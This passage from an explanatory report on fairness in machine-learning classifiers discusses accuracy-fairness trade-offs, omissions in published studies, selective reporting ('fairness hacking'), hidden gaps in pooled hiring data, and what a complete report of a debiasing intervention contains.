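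Equalizing the rates then means applying different standards to different groups. Under parity in that example, the lender refuses someone in A with a 60% chance of repaying and accepts someone in B with a 35% chance. The trade-off is more defaults, and if default damages a borrower's credit, the constraint can hurt the group it was meant to protect.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also regard biased labels as a serious problem, and their argument for a single threshold depends on the probabilities being right in every group. Cooper and Abrams's argument does not refute the theorems, which apply to a lender whose labels are trustworthy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts that a lender can investigate, starting with how its labels were produced. Accuracy figures cannot settle the remaining question of whether a gap in outcomes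 is objectionable even when every probability is right, for instance because past exclusion caused the difference in risk.

### Why no number of points fits every case

A universal limit, such as "no more than two points of accuracy", would not be a reliable test even if everyone agreed on the value judgments. Both of the lender's interventions would meet it, despite their opposite effects on recall, and so would a model that gives everyone the same answer on the census mobility task.

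A two-point drop in accuracy is far too large to accept when the classifier is used to pick a short list. On El Salvador's list of 10,000 students, a one-point drop in accuracy corresponds to a 15-point drop in precision, which means 1,500 students who would have left school no longer get support.

The two-point limit would also penalize lenders with good data. A perfect classifier constrained to parity would exceed the limit while still being 92% accurate, whereas the lender with moderately informative columns reaches only 74.8% with no fairness constraint. Because the trade-off curve is convex, as Zeng and colleagues proved, that lender could halve its selection gap within the limit but not close it.

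## What published studies leave out and what a full report contains

A lender needs researchers to publish certain numbers before it can set a margin, weigh the two kinds of error and check for levelling down. Literature surveys show that many papers omit some of these numbers.

### What surveys of the literature found

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 341 publications on fairness interventions for tabular data. The last search was in July 2022, so the counts exclude more recent papers. Of the 341, 324 contain experiments, and 308 of those compare their results with some kind of reference method.

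| What the experiments include | Publications |
|---|---|
| The Adult dataset | 249 of 324 (77%) |
| The COMPAS dataset | 166 of 324 (51%) |
| Only one type of classifier | 70% |
| Only one fairness measure | 45% |
| How the data were split | 232 of 324 (72%) |
| The number of repeated runs | 143 of 324 (44%) |
| Comparison with the unmodified classifier | 254 of 308 (82%) |
| Comparison with a random method | 13 of 308 (4%) |
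| Comparison with a constant answer | 4 of 308 (1%) |

Readers can't calculate the drop in accuracy from the 54 publications that compare their method with something other than the unmodified classifier. The last row matters because several of the "fair" models in the benchmark experiments matched a model that gives everyone the same answer, and almost no studies compare their method with such a model. The missing information on splits is less serious than it looks, since some datasets come with a standard split.

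Logistic regression appears in 140 publications, random forests in 45 and decision trees in 36. Because most researchers test only one type of classifier, few papers can show whether the same intervention reduces accuracy more for one type than for another.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023) add in *Fairness Hacking* that very few studies give confidence intervals for fairness measures. This omission matters more for fairness results than for accuracy results, because changing the random seed has relatively little effect on accuracy but appears to have a greater effect on fairness (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021, *Directional Bias Amplification*).

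*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) surveys 280 experiments from 142 publications, counting each use of a tabular dataset in a publication as one experiment. It checks which characteristics protected by anti-discrimination law appear in the 36 datasets. None records religion, belief or opinion. Three record disability or health conditions, but no experiment used them as protected characteristics. For 47 of the experiments, the paper, its appendices and its code gave too little information even to guess which characteristic the researchers had protected.

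Researchers also delete small groups or merge them into one "other" group, often because a method handles only two groups. Merging can hide a drop in recall for a small group. Suppose 60 of the lender's 80 qualified applicants in B belong to one ethnic group and 20 to a smaller one, and the baseline model accepts half of each. If an intervention accepts 54 of the 60 and 6 of the 20, recall in B rises from 50% to 75%, as under Intervention 1, but recall in the smaller group falls from 50% to 30%.

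### Choices that make a loss look smaller or larger

When positive labels are rare, a classifier can lose much of its recall with little change in accuracy. Accuracy can also exaggerate a loss in performance. If 25% of labels are positive, lowering the threshold so that recall rises ten points and specificity falls ten points reduces accuracy by five points but leaves balanced accuracy unchanged.

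Tomar (2025) found in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that, on four of the ACS tasks, group-specific thresholds for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points but balanced accuracy by only 5.7. The thresholds were set to maximise balanced accuracy, while the baseline model maximised ordinary accuracy, so some of the 13.3-point drop comes from the change of objective rather than from the fairness requirement. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the baseline one common threshold that also maximises balanced accuracy.

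A single run is a weak basis for naming the best method. Tomar repeated the whole comparison with different random seeds, which also changed the sampled rows, and used a fixed rule to choose the best of five methods each time. The chosen method differed in 53.8% of the pairs of runs.

A weak baseline, such as a model with untuned settings or a badly placed threshold, makes an intervention look better than it is. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined a study of photographs in which a model exaggerated the links between people's gender and the objects around them. The study's measure of exaggeration was 0.040 for the unmodified model and 0.021 after a purpose-built correction. The unmodified model had labelled 75.6% of the people as men when 71.2% were men. When Wang and Russakovsky moved its threshold so that the two shares matched, the measure fell to 0.001 without any fairness method. The same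 check applies to any classifier with a threshold, including tabular ones.

The opposite error occurs when researchers tune only the baseline. In *FairXGBoost*, Ravichandran, Khurana and colleagues (2020) added a fairness penalty to boosted trees, but they tuned the settings without the penalty and reused them with it. Their method lost 4.4 points of accuracy on the Adult dataset, against 1.9 to 3.0 for three other methods. They suspect that the settings did not suit a strong penalty, in which case better tuning would have reduced the drop in accuracy.

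The size of the loss also depends on how much of the gap the researchers close. For the lender with moderately informative columns, all of these statements are true:

- halving the gap in selection rates lowers accuracy by 1.3 points;
- reaching a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 lowers it by 3.0 points;
- reaching full parity lowers it by 3.7 points.

A researcher who reports a method at only one level of fairness influences how much accuracy it appears to lose. Comparisons between methods are more informative at a matched level of fairness. Ravichandran and colleagues compared methods this way, measuring the accuracy each one lost to reach a fairness ratio of at least 0.8. FairXGBoost lost 1.0 points on COMPAS, 0.5 on Bank and none on the Taiwanese credit card data.

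The last figure shows why a report should also include the starting point. The unmodified model already met the target on the credit card data, so no debiasing was needed. The four methods also use different base models, so their drops are measured from different baselines. A method built on a poor model can have a small drop and still be the least accurate of the four, so a report should give the accuracy itself as well as the drop.

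### Four million job applications

Pooling results from different settings can hide a gap completely. Suppose an employer fills warehouse and office jobs with a screening model that recommends these numbers of applicants:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of selection rates (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 120 of 300 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
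| All jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 204 of 400 (51%) | 1.02 |

Applicants from B do worse in both kinds of job but slightly better in the pooled figures, because most of them applied for the jobs that accept a larger share of applicants.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling also hides gaps in real data. Their records come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games, and cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A model scores each applicant's play and recommends those who score above 0.5. Applicants it doesn't recommend are unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

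Across all applications, the model recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, above the 0.8 warning line. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as US guidelines for employers require. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

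| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the correction, the shares of positions would be 17.6% and 8.5%. Pooling by type of occupation hid nearly all the gaps. These figures are probably too low, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the tests left out positions where fewer than 30 people did.

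The company says it tries to debias every model it builds, and outside researchers it funded found that seven of its models were trained with constraints against adverse impact. Meeting a constraint on training data doesn't guarantee small gaps among the people who later apply for a particular job.

The study has no data on how well the applicants would have performed, so it can't show how the debiasing affected accuracy or recall. Pooling results across branches could also hide a loss in either. If an intervention lowers accuracy by six points at one of the lender's branches and raises it by two at another of equal size, the pooled result is a two-point drop, which matches neither branch.

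### Choosing the measure or the groups after seeing the results

Meding and Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking" for selective reporting that makes a classifier look fairer than it is. They took the idea from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. They distinguish between choosing which groups to compare on a single measure and choosing the measure itself.

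Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a classifier treats everyone alike and a researcher tests 20 unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a 0.25% level.

A company that wants to appear fair has the opposite incentive, and correcting for multiple tests can work in its favour. Suppose a lender finds a recall gap of 15 points with a standard error of 6.25. Tested alone, the gap is significant (p = 0.016). If the lender also tests 19 irrelevant characteristics and applies the correction, the gap is no longer significant. The correction guards against false alarms but doesn't show that a gap is small. To show that, the lender needs to set a margin beforehand, just as it does for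 a loss of accuracy.

The choice of measure gives even more freedom, since Hort and colleagues counted 109 different fairness measures in the papers they reviewed. These are the gaps between A and B, in points, for the 1,000 applicants in the main example:

| Gap between A and B | Baseline model | Intervention 1 (more of B) | Intervention 2 (fewer of A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 25.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
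| Recall | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy | 5.0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Precision | 8.3 | 25.0 | 19.0 |

Analysts can support different conclusions by choosing which correct figures to report. One who prefers Intervention 2 can report only the first three rows, where it has or ties for the smallest gap. One who prefers Intervention 1 can report only recall and accuracy, and one who opposes any intervention can report only precision.

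Researchers who register their plan with a neutral party before the experiment commit themselves to one of these rows. Meding and Hagendorff recommend registration and corrections for multiple tests when the problem is the choice of groups, but consider remedies for the choice of measures to be still at an early stage. Part of the difficulty is that no measure is right for every case, so a company can nearly always give a plausible reason for the one it picked. They use the COMPAS dispute as an example of such a choice, but concede that neither ProPublica nor Northpointe can be said to have manipulated anything.

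### What a full report contains

A complete report of an intervention's effects needs six items.

1. **The origin of the labels and the rows.** The report should explain who recorded each outcome, what might have biased them, which rows the researchers dropped and which groups they merged. If they have a more trustworthy second label for some people, they should score both models on it as well. The credit officer's errors made a three-point gain look like a two-point loss, and no amount of detail about the original labels would have revealed the gain.
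2. **A tuned baseline model.** The researchers should give the baseline the same number of trial settings as the intervention and choose both on validation data. The accuracy of the best constant answer belongs beside it, because it shows how much accuracy there was to lose.
3. **The plan and the margins, with their date.** The plan names the groups, the main fairness measure and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and recall. A reader can then check whether the published measure is the one that the researchers chose in advance.
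4. **True and false positives and negatives for every group.** With these four counts, a reader can calculate any of the measures in the previous table, including those that the researchers left out. Two characteristics need counts for the combined groups too.
5. **The number of decisions that changed, with an interval for each change.** The four counts are not enough for this. If accuracy falls from 82% to 80% among 1,000 people, the intervention may have changed as few as 20 decisions or as many as 380. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −2.9 to −1.1 points in the first case and from −5.8 to +1.8 in the second.
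6. **The trade-off curve, or accuracy at a matched level of fairness.** Without it, readers can't compare an intervention that closes the whole gap with one that closes half.

A full report takes more space than an abstract allows, but little extra work. The researchers already have both models' predictions, so the fourth and fifth items only require counting. Tuning the baseline takes computing time, and the first item can be expensive if it means collecting new labels.

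### The lender's report, filled in

Suppose the lender tuned its baseline and both interventions on separate applicants, trying 20 settings for each. Before testing, it chose recall as the fairness measure and set margins of 4 points for accuracy and 5 points for overall recall. Its report also describes how the credit officer recorded the labels and gives the results on the corrected labels.

| | Baseline model | Intervention 1 | Intervention 2 |
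|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: TP, FN, FP, TN | 180, 60, 60, 300 | 180, 60, 60, 300 | 120, 120, 20, 340 |
| Group B: TP, FN, FP, TN | 40, 40, 20, 300 | 60, 20, 60, 260 | 40, 40, 20, 300 |
| Accuracy (best constant answer 68.0%) | 82.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Change in accuracy, 95% interval | – | −2.0 (−3.5 to −0.5) | −2.0 (−3.96 to −0.04) |
| Within the 4-point accuracy margin? | – | yes | yes, barely |
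| Recall, A and B | 75% and 50% | 75% and 75% | 50% and 50% |
| Recall gap, 95% interval | 25 (13 to 37) | 0 (−11 to 11) | 0 (−13 to 13) |
| Change in overall recall, 95% interval | – | +6.25 (+3.6 to +8.9) | −18.75 (−23.0 to −14.5) |
| Within the 5-point recall margin? | – | yes | no |
| Loans gained by qualified and unqualified people | – | 20 and 40, all in B | none |
| Loans lost by qualified and unqualified people | – | none | 60 and 40, all in A |
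| Accuracy with the recall gap halved | – | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on the corrected labels | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |

"Accuracy fell by two points and the recall gap closed" accurately describes both interventions, but readers could not tell from it that Intervention 2 levels down, closing the gap by lowering the higher group's recall.

The row for the halved gap assumes that the lender applies each intervention to a random half of the people whose decision it would change. Accuracy is 81.0% both times, so the two interventions have the same trade-off curve between accuracy and the recall gap. That curve is usually the most detailed result in a paper, but the differences between the interventions appear in the overall recall, the counts and the changed decisions.

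The intervals for the recall gap reach 11 and 13 points, so the lender can truthfully write that it measured no gap, but not that it reduced the gap to 10 points or less.

### Turning a curve into one number

Researchers comparing several methods often want a single score for each curve. Fairea uses the area between an intervention and a naive line. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses two other areas, hypervolume and inverted hypervolume.

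Hypervolume is calculated from a reference point with lower accuracy and a larger gap than every result. Each result on the curve forms a rectangle with that point, and the score is the total area the rectangles cover, so a higher score is better. For example, with a reference point of 68% accuracy and a 30-point gap, a method with 80% accuracy and no gap covers 12 × 30 = 360 squared points, while a method with 83% accuracy and a 10-point gap covers 15 × 20 = 300.

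The ranking can depend on the reference point. If the reference accuracy is 75% instead of 68%, the first method covers 5 × 30 = 150 and the second covers 8 × 20 = 160, so the second ranks higher. Sakata and Fukuchi acknowledge this and report that their ranking of methods stayed largely the same when they changed the reference point.

Hypervolume also ignores bad results. If the first method gives 70% accuracy and a 20-point gap at another setting, the new rectangle lies inside the old one and the score stays at 360. Inverted hypervolume puts the reference point at the best corner, so bad results cover more area and a smaller score is better. With a best corner of 84% accuracy and no gap, the bad result raises the score from zero to 14 × 20 = 280.

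Sakata and Fukuchi compared their new method, GFB, with four others on COMPAS, and different methods did better on each of the two scores. FairBayes sets a separate threshold for each group, and GFB first trains a network whose outputs suit such thresholds. FairBiNN and EPO build fairness into the training of a separate model for each setting, and YOTO trains one model for all settings.

| COMPAS | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Inverted hypervolume (lower is better) |
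|---|---|---|
| FairBiNN | 0.841 | 0.216 |
| EPO | 0.819 | 0.221 |
| GFB | 0.816 | 0.140 |
| FairBayes | 0.760 | 0.172 |
| YOTO | 0.644 | 0.366 |

FairBiNN has the best single results but also some poor ones, and a lender that must pick one setting may care only about the best result. FairBayes moves from fourth place to second. The top three differ in hypervolume by less than the spread between runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.074 for FairBiNN and 0.038 for GFB.

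Either area is useful for comparing methods across many settings, but neither can replace the counts for each group. The axes are accuracy and the gap in selection rates, so neither area depends on which group gained or lost. If the lender used the recall gap instead, its two interventions would have identical scores on both measures.

### Existing guidance

Existing reporting formats already cover parts of the list. Model cards, which a group led by Margaret Mitchell proposed in 2019, are short documents that accompany a model and give its decision threshold and its performance for each group and combination of groups. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, has 27 items. They cover how researchers defined and assessed the outcome, as well as performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. Both formats mainly describe one model, so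 a developer could follow either for the altered classifier without reporting its accuracy before the intervention.

Authors submitting to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, fill out a checklist on whether their paper gives error bars and explains its data splits and settings. They may answer no if they give a reason. Error bars on two separate accuracies would satisfy the checklist, but a reader needs the interval for the paired difference between them.

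New York City's Local Law 144 is binding, but narrower. Employers that use automated hiring tools must publish an audit with selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. These audits do not report accuracy or recall. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's example calculation seems to merge all positions and employers, a practice that hid the gaps in their own data.

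Tomar proposes nine items for audits where some people's group is unknown. Auditors would

- list every method they considered, the rule they used to choose among them, and any methods that produced identical predictions;
- give the results of a rerun with a different seed, the share of people whose group is known, and whether some groups are missing more often than others;
- report gaps for combined groups, the accuracy of the worst-off group, and how often a different group becomes the worst off.

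The most useful addition is a rerun with every label present, which shows how often the recommended method changes when nothing is hidden. When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the interventions, the recommended method changed in 37.3% of cases, but it changed in 53.8% of reruns with every label present. The 37.3% alone therefore doesn't show that hiding labels did serious damage. The comparison is not quite even, because the reruns also drew new rows and the runs with hidden labels did not.

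Checking for identical predictions shows when two differently named interventions produce the same model. With no group labels, reweighing gives every row the same weight and so reproduces the baseline model exactly. An auditor who then recommends "reweighing" instead of "no intervention" has changed only the name. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate at which recommendations changed with no labels fell from 60.2% to 43.7%.

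The accuracy of the worst-off group needs careful interpretation, because accuracy can fall in a group that benefits. Tomar found that the thresholds for equalized odds lowered it by 13.3 points, the same as for the whole population, and concluded that they level everyone down. For the lender, this measure would flag Intervention 2, which lowers accuracy in A from 80% to 76.7%. But under Intervention 1, accuracy in B falls from 85% to 80% while its recall rises from 50% to 75%. Balanced accuracy in B rises from 71.9% to 78.1%, so the fall in balanced accuracy that Tomar also measured is better evidence of levelling down. Recall for each group would be better still, but it is not among the nine items.

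Tomar hid the group labels only from the interventions and used all of them to measure the results. Most organisations lack labels at both stages, so their measurements carry an extra uncertainty that the experiment leaves out. Suppose 16 of the 80 qualified applicants in B did not state their group, and Intervention 1 accepts 48 of the other 64. The lender would measure a recall of 75% in B, but the true figure would be 60% if the intervention refused all 16 and 80% if it accepted them all. Organisations can at least show the size of this uncertainty by reporting the counts for people of unknown group in a separate row, which lets readers work out such limits.
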